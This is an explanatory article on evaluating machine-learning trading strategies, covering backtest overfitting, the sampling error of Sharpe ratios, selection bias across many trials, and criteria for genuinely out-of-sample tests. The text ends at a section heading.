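# Judging machine-learning trading strategies: backtest overfitting, buy-and-hold benchmarks and the economic value of forecasts

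## Backtests, learned trading rules and the Sharpe ratio

A trading rule is a procedure for deciding, from the information available at one moment, what to hold until the next. A rule can be as simple as "crossing moving averages", in which an investor owns a stock whenever its average price over a short recent window is above its average over a longer one. For a learned rule, a person chooses the inputs and a type of model, and a program searches for the settings that best fit past data. With machine learning, there may be hundreds of inputs and thousands of settings.

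Before risking money on a trading rule, people usually run a backtest, which simulates how the rule would have performed on historical data. Learned rules often make large profits in backtests, but what those profits show is much less clear, because the same data were often used to develop the rule. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, reviewed public research up to the end of August 2026. They found real progress in prediction and some very strong historical results, but the evidence did not establish that any general type of AI system earns lasting profits after accounting for costs and risk.

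### From data to forecast to position

Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's return on a stock index, and each evening an investor puts everything into either the index or cash. The model's only input is x, the index's return over the past month. Its forecast is a + b·x, where a program has fitted the parameters a and b to past days. If a = 0.02% and b = 0.01, the forecast for tomorrow is 0.05% after a month in which the index gained 3%, and −0.02% after a month in which it lost 4%.

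The investor then has to turn the forecast into a position. If cash pays 0.01% a day, the obvious rule is to hold the index when the forecast is above 0.01% and cash otherwise. The investor's exposure, the fraction of wealth in the risky asset, is 1 after the good month and 0 after the bad one. Changing exposure to a market in response to forecasts of its return is called market timing.

Finally the position earns something. The useful quantity is the excess return, which is the return minus what cash paid over the same period. Writing w for exposure, r for the index's return and c for the return on cash:

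excess return of the rule = w × (r − c) − trading costs

If the investor holds the index on a day it rises 0.40%, the excess return before costs is 0.39%. On a day in cash, the excess return is zero, whatever the index does.

Zhu and Cai write that "a forecast is not a portfolio." The same forecasts could support many other positions. An investor could, for example, hold half in stocks when the forecast is only slightly positive, or change nothing until the forecast has moved substantially. If each switch costs 0.05% of wealth, fifty switches a year cost about 2.5%, which is a lot to recover through better prediction. The fuller equation in their review also subtracts the price movement caused by the investor's own orders, losses from delay, and the cost of borrowing. Any of these deductions, or a poor choice of positions, can keep an accurate forecast from making money.

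### Fitting a model, choosing a model, testing a rule

The example so far has two fitted parameters, but somebody also chose the past month's return as the input, rather than the past week's or the past year's. People usually make this choice among models by looking at data too. Typically, they would fit a and b on the years 2000 to 2014 for each of four window lengths, then keep the version that makes the most money from 2015 to 2018. The years 2015 to 2018 are then validation data, which means data used to compare models already fitted on other data. Each of the four versions is a trial, meaning a strategy configuration whose backtest result the researcher or program has seen.

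Performance is in-sample when it comes from data that the researcher or program used to design, fit or choose the rule. It is out-of-sample when it comes from data that was not used for any of these purposes. The profits of 2015 to 2018 are in-sample because they were used to choose the window length. This is easy to overlook because a and b were not fitted to those validation years. Only a period that the researcher had left alone, perhaps 2019 to 2025, could give an out-of-sample result.

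Both steps can lead to overfitting. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) write in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that this happens when a model "targets particular observations rather than a general structure". A flexible model's parameters can fit accidents of the fitting period, and a long enough list of models will include one that happens to suit the accidents of the validation period. Backtest overfitting means either fitting or choosing a strategy to match the noise of a particular historical sample, so that its measured performance exceeds what it can repeat. Bailey and colleagues point out that people can overfit entry thresholds, position sizes and stop-losses (rules for selling after a loss of a given size) as well as the forecasting equation.

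Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, isolated the second step in an experiment. They built an artificial classification problem whose true error rates they could compute, and drew 1,000 separate samples of 64 points from it. On each sample they tuned the model's hyper-parameters, the settings that govern how the fitting works, to minimise the cross-validation error. This error is measured by holding back one part of the sample at a time, fitting the model on the rest and testing it on the part held back. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout the tuning, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because further tuning only fitted peculiarities of the 64 points. Scoring every candidate on held-back data did not prevent overfitting, because the tuning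 used those scores repeatedly. Their problem had a strong pattern to find, whereas patterns in stock returns are faint, which leaves more noise for the tuning to fit.

Choosing among models can still be sound. In *Financial Machine Learning*, Kelly and Xiu (2023) treat searching through many models as a defining part of machine learning, and pair it with regularization, their term for techniques that limit a model's size unless extra complexity seems likely to improve predictions on new data. Regularization reduces overfitting, but researchers still have to choose how much to apply, and they usually use data to make that choice too.

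The standard way to imitate real use with time-ordered data is a walk-forward test, which repeatedly fits on past data only and trades the next period. In the example, the program would fit a and b on 2000 to 2014 and trade 2015, then fit again on 2000 to 2015 and trade 2016, and so on. The idea is older than the current wave of machine learning. Pesaran and Timmermann (1995), in *Predictability of Stock Returns*, asked whether investors could have used economic data to beat holding the US market index. *A Recursive Modelling Approach to Predicting UK Stock Returns* later extended their method to British monthly returns from 1970 to 1992, imitating an investor who searches for a forecasting model in "real time".

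A walk-forward test does not by itself make a result out-of-sample. If a researcher tests fifty rules this way and keeps the winner, they have used the whole test period to choose the rule. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, therefore requires that every step in selecting the rule, from preparing the data to the final choice, use only data from before the evaluation period.

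### The Sharpe ratio and its sampling error

A trading rule's average return is hard to interpret without its risk, because an investor can raise the average by borrowing to invest more in the same rule. The usual measure of return relative to risk is the Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe. It is the average excess return over cash divided by the standard deviation of excess returns. A rule that beats cash by 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a ratio of 0.5. An investor who keeps half of their wealth in that rule and half in cash halves both numbers, so the ratio stays at 0.5.

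People normally state the ratio per year. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of excess returns over one period, and there are q periods in a year, then

SR = (μ / σ) × √q

because the mean grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of independent returns grows only with its square root.

The true μ and σ are unknown. A backtest gives estimates of them from one stretch of history, and another stretch of the same length would have given different ones. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how much the estimated ratio varies from sample to sample. In the simplest case, with independent returns that all follow one normal distribution, the standard error of an annual ratio from y years of data is approximately

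√( (1 + SR² / 2q) / y )

For monthly data and a true ratio of 0.5, the term SR²/2q is about 0.01. Unless the ratio is very high or the periods are very long, one can drop this term and approximate the standard error as 1/√y.

Suppose a five-year backtest gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The standard error is 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.4. That range includes both negative ratios and ratios higher than most fund managers achieve. A rule with a true ratio of zero would score 0.5 or better over five years about 13% of the time, so this result isn't enough to distinguish the rule from a worthless one.

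| Years of data | Standard error of the ratio | Smallest measured ratio that differs from zero at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Switching from monthly to daily data barely helps. It multiplies the number of observations by about twenty, but the formula depends on the number of years. The average growth rate of an investment over five years depends only on its value at the start and at the end, and looking more often in between adds nothing to what those two numbers reveal about the average. (It does sharpen the estimate of the standard deviation, which was never the main difficulty.)

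The same arithmetic makes good rules hard to recognise. If a rule's true Sharpe ratio is 0.5, even a one-sided test on five years of returns has only about a 30% chance of finding that the ratio is above zero at the 5% level. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a rule is useless. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* lists ignoring a test's power, its chance of detecting a good rule, among five common errors in interpreting Sharpe ratios. Two others are ignoring the sample size and not adjusting for the number of strategies tried.

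The 1/√y rule is too optimistic in some cases. If one month's return tends to resemble the last, multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 gives the wrong annual figure, and Lo found that this could overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%. Volatility also clusters, with calm and turbulent months each tending to run together. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive a standard error that allows for this clustering. Every figure in the table also assumes a single rule fixed in advance, and the best of a hundred rules must meet a much higher threshold.

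### Why returns are hard to learn

Financial returns are much harder for a program to learn from than pictures of faces, partly because patterns in returns can change when traders act on them. There are also far fewer data. A face-recognition program can train on millions of pictures, while data sets for questions about the whole market often hold only a few hundred monthly observations, as Kelly and Xiu note. These data sets grow by one observation a month, and researchers cannot rerun the history of the US stock market to get more.

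The signal in those few observations is also weak. Prices move mostly on news, which by definition people did not foresee. R², a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts explain. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) reports that the best machine-learning models reach an out-of-sample R² of 1–2% for monthly market returns. At least 98% of the variation is therefore effectively noise to the model, and a flexible model can fit a great deal of noise.

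Chen and colleagues argue that a model with many parameters and little data makes large estimation errors, which hide whatever predictability exists, so they do not conclude that markets are nearly unpredictable. They derive a quantity L, computable from the inputs and the fitting method, such that the true R² is at least (measured R² + L) / (1 + L). If the measured R² is zero and L is 0.25, the true R² is at least 20%. They report roughly the same lower bound for the US market, where their own models had a negative out-of-sample R². The derivation assumes that noise is independent and equally variable from one period to the next, which is not true of market returns. The bound is a reason not to treat a failed forecast as proof that no pattern exists, but even if it is right, an investor cannot trade on a pattern that nobody has enough data to estimate.

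Because markets change, a longer history does not necessarily make a backtest more reliable. Pesaran and Timmermann found that economic variables had fairly little power to predict US stock returns in the calm 1960s, but enough in the volatile 1970s that investors could have profited after transaction costs. A model fitted to one decade would have been a poor guide to the other.

Part of the change comes from investors themselves. When they find a pattern, they trade on it, and their trades move prices until the pattern is gone. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, expect stable patterns to "self-destruct" once many investors discover them. According to *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026), a signal may fade before anyone has enough data to estimate it well enough to profit. By the 1/√y rule, it takes about fifteen years of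 returns to tell a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from zero, and few trading patterns can be relied on to last that long.

### The null hypothesis of unpredictable returns

Claiming that a trading rule "works" means rejecting a null hypothesis under which it does not. The natural null hypothesis is that excess returns are unpredictable, so the expected excess return for the next period is the same constant whatever an investor knows today. In symbols, E[r | information] = E[r], where r now stands for the market's excess return.

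That constant need not be zero. Nikolopoulos sets it to zero because he runs a researcher's whole procedure on artificial data with no real pattern to find, and rejects the procedure if it still shows a significant profit. Investors in real stock indices, however, expect payment for bearing risk. As *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000) explains, prices in an efficient market may trend upwards by enough to provide that payment, while their movements away from the trend remain unpredictable.

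The distinction changes what a backtest can prove. Before costs, the average excess return of a timing rule splits exactly into two parts:

average of (w × r) = (average w) × (average r) + covariance of w and r

The covariance is positive if the rule tends to hold more of the market before the market does well, and it is the only part that reflects timing. If returns are unpredictable, its expected value is zero. The other part is what the investor gets for being in the market at all.

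Suppose an investor tosses a coin every evening and holds the index only after heads. If the index beats cash by an average of 6% a year with a standard deviation of 15%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.4. The investor is in the market half the time, so the strategy earns an average of 3% a year over cash and has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.28. Over fifty years the standard error of that ratio is about 0.14, so the expected result is two standard errors above zero. The strategy therefore has about an even chance of passing a conventional test of whether its average return over cash differs from zero, and more data would raise that chance.

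Measures of forecast accuracy have the same problem. Chen and colleagues compute R² against a forecast of zero, so someone who knew the 6% average and forecast 0.5% every month would score about 1.3% in this imaginary market. Some tests do use the right null hypothesis. Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, built one whose statistic is the scaled return of a trading strategy.

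Even rejecting the right null hypothesis would not show that a forecast offers free profit. Expected returns may rise when risk does, or when investors are less willing to bear it, and an investor who uses a model to detect such times is paid for holding stocks when others would rather not. A large simulated profit therefore leaves open whether the result is real or the search fit noise, whether the strategy beats holding the asset, and whether it is worth money to an investor after costs and risk.

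## Why the best of many backtests overstates future returns

If a researcher picks a worthless strategy before looking at the data, its Sharpe ratio measured over five years will be zero on average, with a standard error of about 0.45. But a researcher who tries many strategies and keeps the best will usually report a ratio well above zero, even if all of them are worthless.

### The expected maximum of N noise strategies

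Suppose a researcher backtests ten strategies on one year of data, and the strategies' excess returns are independent noise with a mean of zero. By the 1/√y rule, each measured annualized Sharpe ratio is roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each strategy has a 16% chance of scoring above 1. The chance that all ten score below 1 is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%, so the researcher has about an 82% chance of finding at least one ratio above 1.

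Bailey and colleagues approximate the average score of the best of N such strategies as

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × z(1/N) + γ × z(1/(eN))

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. For N = 10, the two z values are 1.28 and 1.79, and their weighted average is 1.57. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws, and it is most accurate for large N. The exact average of the largest of ten draws is 1.54. Like the other nine strategies, the winner has no skill, so its expected ratio in the following year is zero.

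A simpler expression, √(2 ln N), is an upper bound on the average maximum score, E[max]. For any positive t, exp(t × max) is no larger than the sum of exp(t × score) over all N strategies, and each term in that sum has an expected value of exp(t²/2). Applying Jensen's inequality, taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). The derivation does not require independence, so the bound also holds for correlated strategies.

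With y years of data, every score shrinks by a factor of √y, and so does the expected maximum.

| Trials (N) | Expected best ratio, 1 year | Upper bound, 1 year | Expected best ratio, 5 years | Years of data that keep the expected best at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.15 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 2.76 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 3.03 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.72 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
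| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 5.26 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

The expected highest one-year Sharpe ratio rises quickly with the first few strategies tried and then very slowly. Going from one strategy to ten adds about 1.6, roughly as much as going from a thousand to a million. Trying ten ideas by hand therefore produces a good part of the overstatement that a large computer search can produce.

### The minimum backtest length

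The last column of the table is what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. If a researcher has made N trials and wants the expected best ratio among worthless strategies to be no higher than some target, they need

minimum length in years ≈ (E[max] / target)² < 2 ln N / target²

where E[max] is the one-year figure. With 45 trials and a target of 1, the approximation gives 5 years. The simpler bound gives 7.6 years, so it errs on the side of asking for too much data.

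If someone tests 45 independent worthless strategies on five years of data, the best ratio is 1 on average, but the chance that it exceeds 1 is only about 44%. It takes about 235 trials to raise that chance to 95%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that anyone who makes more than 45 trials is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1. Even so, the minimum length is not a safe threshold, because a backtest of that length still leaves about a 44% chance of being fooled. Bailey and colleagues themselves call the condition necessary but not sufficient.

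An investor needs to know N, the number of backtests tried, to apply these results, but researchers almost never report it. Bailey and colleagues compare the omission to an old fraud. A manager emails a market forecast to 1,024 people, telling half that prices will rise next month and half that they will fall. Each month the manager drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row and doesn't know about the other 1,023 recipients.

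N can also be large without anyone intending a big search. Each on/off setting in a strategy doubles the number of versions, so seven settings give 128, and the expected best one-year Sharpe ratio among them is above 2.6. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and looked for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the entry day, the holding period, the stop-loss and the direction of the bet, which gave 8,800 combinations. The best rule entered on the eleventh business day of the month and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search gave a probability below 1% that the true ratio was negative.

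### Fitting weights to noise

A researcher doesn't have to pick one strategy from the list. They can also combine several, and this is closer to what a learning program does. Suppose each of k signals gives a noise strategy, and call their measured annual Sharpe ratios over y years s₁ to s_k. Each has mean 0 and variance 1/y. If the strategies are independent and equally volatile, a combination with weights w₁ to w_k has a measured ratio of

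Σ wᵢsᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(Σ sᵢ²), and weights proportional to the sᵢ achieve that maximum. The best squared ratio is therefore a sum of k squares, each with expected value 1/y, so its expected value is k/y.

Fitting weights to ten signals with no predictive power over five years of data gives a squared in-sample Sharpe ratio of 2, or a Sharpe ratio of about 1.4. The expected ratio out of sample is zero, because the weights reflect only past noise. Picking the best of the ten signals instead would give an in-sample ratio of about 0.7, and a researcher would have to try roughly 700 independent strategies to reach 1.4 this way. Selection inflates the ratio at most in proportion to √(ln N), where N is the number of strategies tried, whereas fitting inflates it in proportion to √k, where k is the number of signals.

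Fitting also spoils signals that do have some value. Let S be the ratio that the best possible weights would earn. Weights fitted to y years of data then give approximately

in-sample ratio: √(S² + k/y)
out-of-sample ratio: S² / √(S² + k/y)

With S = 0.5, ten signals and five years of data, the backtest shows a Sharpe ratio of 1.5, but the investor later gets about 0.17. Most of the fitted weights reflect noise, so the investor takes a lot of risk on bets that earn nothing on average.

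Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, describe two programs that let anyone try both routes on random data. The first searches seasonal rules like the one above. In their example, it found a rule with a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 in-sample and −0.18 on the data held back. The second, the Tenure Maker, builds a forecasting equation for 1,250 random returns by adding whichever lags, powers, rolling sums and cross-products of past returns raise the Sharpe ratio. They report that these equations tend to reach higher ratios than the seasonal rules.

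### Correlated trials

The trials in a real search usually overlap. A rule based on a 200-day moving average makes nearly the same trades as one based on 201 days, so testing both amounts to little more than one trial. If the 8,800 combinations in the seasonal search had been independent, the expected best ratio over four years would have been about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, about what one would expect from a hundred independent trials, though a single run gives only a rough estimate.

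Nikolopoulos estimates the effective number of trials from the correlations between the strategies' results:

N_eff = N² / (sum of all squared entries in the correlation matrix)

If the N strategies are independent, the only nonzero entries are the N on the diagonal, each equal to 1, so N_eff = N. If the strategies are all identical, all N² entries are 1, so N_eff = 1.

He then ran two kinds of search on a thousand simulated return histories containing no pattern. In the independent search, every trial used a new random predictor. In the correlated search, the trials were different settings of a single model. He reported t-statistics, which equal the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, and took their absolute values because an investor can reverse a rule that reliably loses. The average absolute t-statistic for a single noise strategy is therefore 0.80 rather than zero.

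| Trials | Type of search | Effective number | In-sample statistic of the winner | Walk-forward statistic of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Independent | 25 | 2.28 | 0.83 |
| 100 | Independent | 100 | 2.76 | 0.81 |
| 200 | Independent | 200 | 2.99 | 0.79 |
| 25 | Correlated | 1.8 | 1.61 | 0.79 |
| 100 | Correlated | 1.8 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| 200 | Correlated | 1.8 | 1.74 | 0.79 |

In the independent search, the winner's in-sample statistic exceeds the usual significance threshold of 1.96 on average after only 25 trials. Nikolopoulos kept the walk-forward period out of the selection, so the walk-forward results stay at the level of pure noise throughout. Correlation between trials slows the inflation but does not stop it. Even when the effective number of trials is below 2, the winner's in-sample statistic is about twice what noise would give without a search.

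The formula works well when strategies fall into groups of near-copies. With 500 strategies in ten such groups, it gives an effective number of 10.1 and predicts an average winning statistic of 1.95, against 1.90 in the simulation. It does much worse when strategies are only moderately similar. For 500 strategies with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, it gives an effective number of 2.8 and predicts a statistic of 1.34, but the simulation produced 2.56, about as high as fifty independent trials would produce. At that correlation, 40% of each strategy's variance is still its own noise. The researcher can pick the luckiest of 500 draws of that noise, so a low effective number does not rule out that the best backtest won by luck.

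People who use machine learning often compare hundreds of settings of one model. Nikolopoulos tuned XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, over 400 settings on data that contained no patterns. The effective number of independent trials was only 2.9, yet the best setting passed the 5% significance test in-sample in 88% of the simulations.

Turning forecasts into trades can increase the effect of luck on the best backtest. Nikolopoulos took 1,000 forecasts with correlations of 0.9 and compared trading in proportion to each forecast with trading only when it was unusually strong. The winning statistic averaged 1.82 with proportional trading and 2.63 with selective trading, because the selective rules overlap less with one another than the forecasts do.

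Correlation between signals offers even less protection against fitting. If two signals are nearly the same, a program can fit the noise in their difference by buying one and selling the other. The expected squared ratio stays at k/y unless some signals are exact combinations of others or the researcher limits the weights through regularization.

### Whether overfitting predicts losses

By the reasoning so far, an overfitted strategy with no merit earns nothing on average before costs. Bailey and colleagues argue that it will often lose money, because of what they call compensation effects. If unusually good periods tend to be followed by bad ones, as when a bubble bursts or too many investors crowd into one trade, a search for the best past performance will pick strategies that are likely to do badly next.

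Simulated random walks show how the best of many backtests can overstate future returns. In one experiment, each walk had 1,000 steps, with the first half treated as in-sample and the second as out-of-sample. When the steps were independent, the walks with the best in-sample results had an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in-sample and about zero out-of-sample. When the walks were shifted so that all had the same average return over the full 1,000 steps, the relation between the halves was strongly negative, and the best backtests had the worst results later.

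That negative relation is entirely arithmetic. If a path averages a in its first half, b in its second half and m overall, then b = 2m − a. When m is the same for every path, each extra point of average return in the first half lowers the second-half average by exactly one point, as it would with dice rolls. Giving every path the same m requires knowing its second-half returns already, so this experiment can't show what happens to an investor whose future returns have yet to occur.

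A similar effect can mislead people who study real histories, though. Suppose a database contains only the strategies whose full record is in the top tenth, and all of them are noise. The correlation between their first-half and second-half performance is about −0.7, because a strategy with a poor first half needed an excellent second half to be included. A researcher could easily mistake this for a market in which strategies that do well tend to do worse afterwards.

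Bailey and colleagues also give an example that doesn't depend on hindsight. They let a strategy's cumulative profit drift back towards a fixed level, closing half the gap every 138 steps. Over the next 500 steps, the strategy loses on average about 92% of what it gained in the first half. A good backtest predicts a loss here, but only because they assumed that profits reverse. No such reversal exists if returns are unpredictable, and an investor could profit from one by betting against the strategies with the best backtests. Bailey and colleagues support the assumption by saying that most hedge fund strategies have serially correlated performance. However, the correlation that Lo found to inflate hedge funds' annual Sharpe ratios has the opposite sign, so good months tend to follow good months.

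Data on published strategies also provide evidence against strong compensation effects. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 strategies from academic journals and compared their Sharpe ratios before and after publication, leaving out those whose rebuilt backtest ratio was below 0.3. The later ratio was on average about 0.57 times the earlier one, and strategies with better backtests did better afterwards. If compensation effects had dominated, strategies with better backtests would have done worse. Many of these strategies presumably had some real merit, so the result doesn't rule out reversals among strategies that are pure noise.

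An overfitted strategy can lose money simply through trading costs. If its true Sharpe ratio is zero before costs, its annual volatility is 10% and its trading costs are 2.5% a year, its Sharpe ratio after costs is −0.25. Bailey and colleagues also point out that an inflated backtest encourages investors to borrow too much, which is dangerous even when the strategy has some value.

### How far results fall in practice

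The calculations above concern strategies with little or no value. Real strategies are a mix of good and bad, and several groups of researchers have measured how much of a backtest's performance persists in later data.

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 algorithms developed by users of Quantopian, a website for writing and testing trading programs. Each had at least six months of data from after its creation. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Even a good predictor would explain little over six months, though, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year of returns is about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, someone who knew every true ratio could have explained only about 11% of the variation in half-year results.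 The gap between backtest and later performance is stronger evidence of overfitting. It was larger for algorithms that their developers had backtested more often, which noise in the later period can't explain.

The best evidence on products that were actually sold comes from *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016), which compared the backtests of 215 strategies with their live performance. Alternative beta strategies are fixed trading rules, marketed by investment banks, that aim to earn returns from sources other than the general rise of the stock market. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live trading than in its backtest, and the most complex strategies had larger falls than the simplest. According to Mathematical Investor, a blog on backtest overfitting, the strategies came from a database of about 3,000, and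 their backtests covered 10.7 years on average. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives the median Sharpe ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live trading between 2005 and 2015.

To get a backtested Sharpe ratio of 1.20 over 10.7 years from worthless strategies, a bank would need to pick the best of more than 10,000 independent trials or fit only about 15 freely chosen weights. The median live ratio was positive, though, so it would be wrong to conclude that the typical product was pure noise.

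LeCompte reports in *Alternative Beta Live* that a follow-up by two of the same researchers covered 349 strategies from 17 banks between 2008 and 2017, with a live Sharpe ratio of 0.88 and an excess return of 0.80% a year. Those two figures imply a volatility of only about 0.9% a year, which is far too low for a typical single strategy. The ratio most likely describes a portfolio of many strategies, whose risks partly cancel out, so it is not comparable with the median of 0.31. The equity strategies alone had a ratio of 0.21.

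McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 company characteristics that published research had found to predict stock returns. For each characteristic, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest (selling short means selling borrowed shares to profit if they fall). The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month during the original study's sample period, 0.402% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.264% after publication. Because the number of months in each period varies across portfolios, McLean and Pontiff also used a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier average. By that measure, returns were 26% lower than in the original sample period between its end and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

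### Overfitting, competition and changed conditions

Overfitting is only one possible reason for these declines. Traders may have learned of a real pattern and competed away its profits, or the conditions that produced it may have changed. The timing of the decline helps distinguish these causes. A pattern that was only noise should disappear as soon as the original sample ends. Competition should start to reduce returns when other traders learn of the pattern. A change in conditions can come at any time and may later reverse.

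McLean and Pontiff estimate the effect of overfitting and similar biases from returns between the end of a study's data and its publication, a gap that averaged 56 months. Returns in that period were already out-of-sample, but few traders knew of the study's results. Returns fell 26% in the gap, which McLean and Pontiff treat as an upper bound on the effect of these biases, since some traders would have read early drafts. Subtracting this from the 58% decline after publication leaves at least 32 percentage points attributable to trading on published research.

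Other evidence in their study supports the competition explanation. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks concerned, and short sellers increased their bets against the stocks that the predictor ranked worst. Returns also fell further for predictors that were cheap to trade on. Overfitting alone gives no reason to expect these changes. To check whether changing market conditions caused the decline in returns after publication, McLean and Pontiff controlled for anything that affected all predictors in the same month, and the decline remained. There is no such check for the bank strategies, whose live records all fall within about ten years that included the 2008 financial crisis, so part of their 73% decline could be due to the period.

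Falck and colleagues put more weight on overfitting. They looked at which features of a strategy predicted a larger decline in its Sharpe ratio. The year of publication explained 30% of the differences between strategies, with each later year adding about five percentage points to the decline. This fits both overfitting and exploitation by traders, because later researchers had more computing power for searching and later traders reacted faster. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%. These were the number of operations needed to compute the signal, and how much the backtest depended on a few stocks or a few extreme observations. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy added almost nothing.

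The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because McLean and Pontiff estimate the average decline in returns, whereas Falck and colleagues explain why some strategies declined more than others. If competition had cut every published strategy's returns by a similar amount, it would explain much of the average decline but not the differences between strategies.

A rough calculation shows how much of the decline sampling noise alone could explain. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of all the strategies researchers tried average zero, with a standard deviation of τ. If the true ratios and the measurement errors are both normally distributed, a ratio measured over y years should on average keep a fraction τ² / (τ² + 1/y) of its size, however researchers chose which results to publish. The strategies that Falck and colleagues studied had about twenty years of data. With τ = 0.5 they should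 have kept 83% of their measured ratios, but they kept about 57%. Noise alone would cause that large a decline only if τ were about 0.26, and then only one candidate in a few thousand would reach 1.15, the average ratio in their backtests. So either researchers tried an enormous number of strategies that they never published, or competition and changed conditions also contributed to the decline.

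Falck and colleagues also tested the strategies in other countries, since the original researchers had found them in US data. After adjusting for the smaller number of stocks in those markets, they found declines of 25% to 50%, similar to the decline in the United States after publication. However, this is not a fully independent test, because the foreign data begin between 1996 and 2007, when many of the strategies were already public and traders abroad could have been using them.

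Falck and colleagues note that competition is a smaller concern, and overfitting a larger one, for someone with a newly learned strategy that nobody else knows about. McLean and Pontiff attribute a fall in returns of at most 26% to overfitting, but that figure is a poor guide here because it comes from peer-reviewed studies of mostly simple signals, with an average of 27 years of data. A program that fits dozens of weights to five or ten years of prices has far more opportunity to fit noise, so its backtest deserves a larger discount.

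## What makes a test out-of-sample

A researcher can test a finished trading rule on data that had no influence on it, instead of guessing how far to discount its backtest. But they can't easily be sure the data had no influence, because facts about the test period can reach the rule through their own memory, a cleaned data file or the model itself.

### An exact criterion

A test that begins at time T is out-of-sample if it meets two conditions:

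1. Everything that defines the test depends only on information available before T. This includes the data cleaning, the inputs, the list of assets, the type of model and its settings, the way forecasts become positions, and the date on which the test will end.
2. During the test, each position depends only on information available when the investor would have had to place the order.

The rule may keep learning during the test, as in a walk-forward test, provided that the researcher fixed the refitting procedure before T.

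A test can be checked against the criterion by asking whether different returns after T would have changed the rule, or the positions taken before those returns arrived. This is easy to try with a computer program. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) altered the later part of a price history and reran two stock-picking models. The correctly built model's scores stayed the same, while the scores of the other model, whose inputs reached three days into the future, changed a lot.

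The criterion includes the end date because a researcher who can stop at any time will tend to stop when the results look good. If someone tests a worthless strategy at the 5% level at the end of each year for ten years, using all the data so far, the chance that at least one test is significant is about 19%.

### Hard cases

A holdout is a stretch of data that a researcher sets aside for a final test. Suppose they test rule A on a five-year holdout, get a poor result, and then develop rule B, which does well on the same five years. Only the result for A is out-of-sample, because the researcher would not have developed B if A had done well. If both rules are worthless and independent, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 9.75%, and the better of the two has an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.25. The bias is small after two tests but grows with each further one.

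A researcher who knows that the market crashed in 2008 can't easily run an out-of-sample test on that year, even if their program has never used the data. They might add a filter that sells stocks when banks' borrowing costs jump and sincerely regard it as common sense, but nobody can show that they would have thought of it without knowing about 2008. If the filter's only effect is to avoid one year in which the index loses 40%, it raises the average annual return over twenty years by two percentage points.

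Many academic studies are "pseudo-out-of-sample": the researcher moves a model forward through history as though each date were the present. A careful study of this kind meets the second condition but usually not the first, because the researcher chose the model after the whole period had passed. Chan and Lee (2026), in *QuantCortex*, tested trading rules on exchange-traded funds and wrote down the analysis for one of their two studies before downloading the data. That limited their freedom to adjust the analysis, but the market history was already public, so they still call the study a historical comparison. They write that independent evidence would have to come from a period kept out of development or from the future.

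Returns recorded after a rule's publication come closer to meeting the criterion, since nobody could have used 2010 returns to design a rule published in 1993. However, a later researcher who picks that rule from many others because it kept working has used those returns to select it.

A whole field can also use up a holdout, even if each researcher tests on it only once. Suppose fifty teams each test one worthless model on the same public ten-year period. The best of the fifty has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 0.7, and its team is the most likely to publish. A newcomer who improves on the published model and tests it on the same ten years gets a result inflated by the earlier search, even though they took no part in it.

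### Five objections to a single holdout

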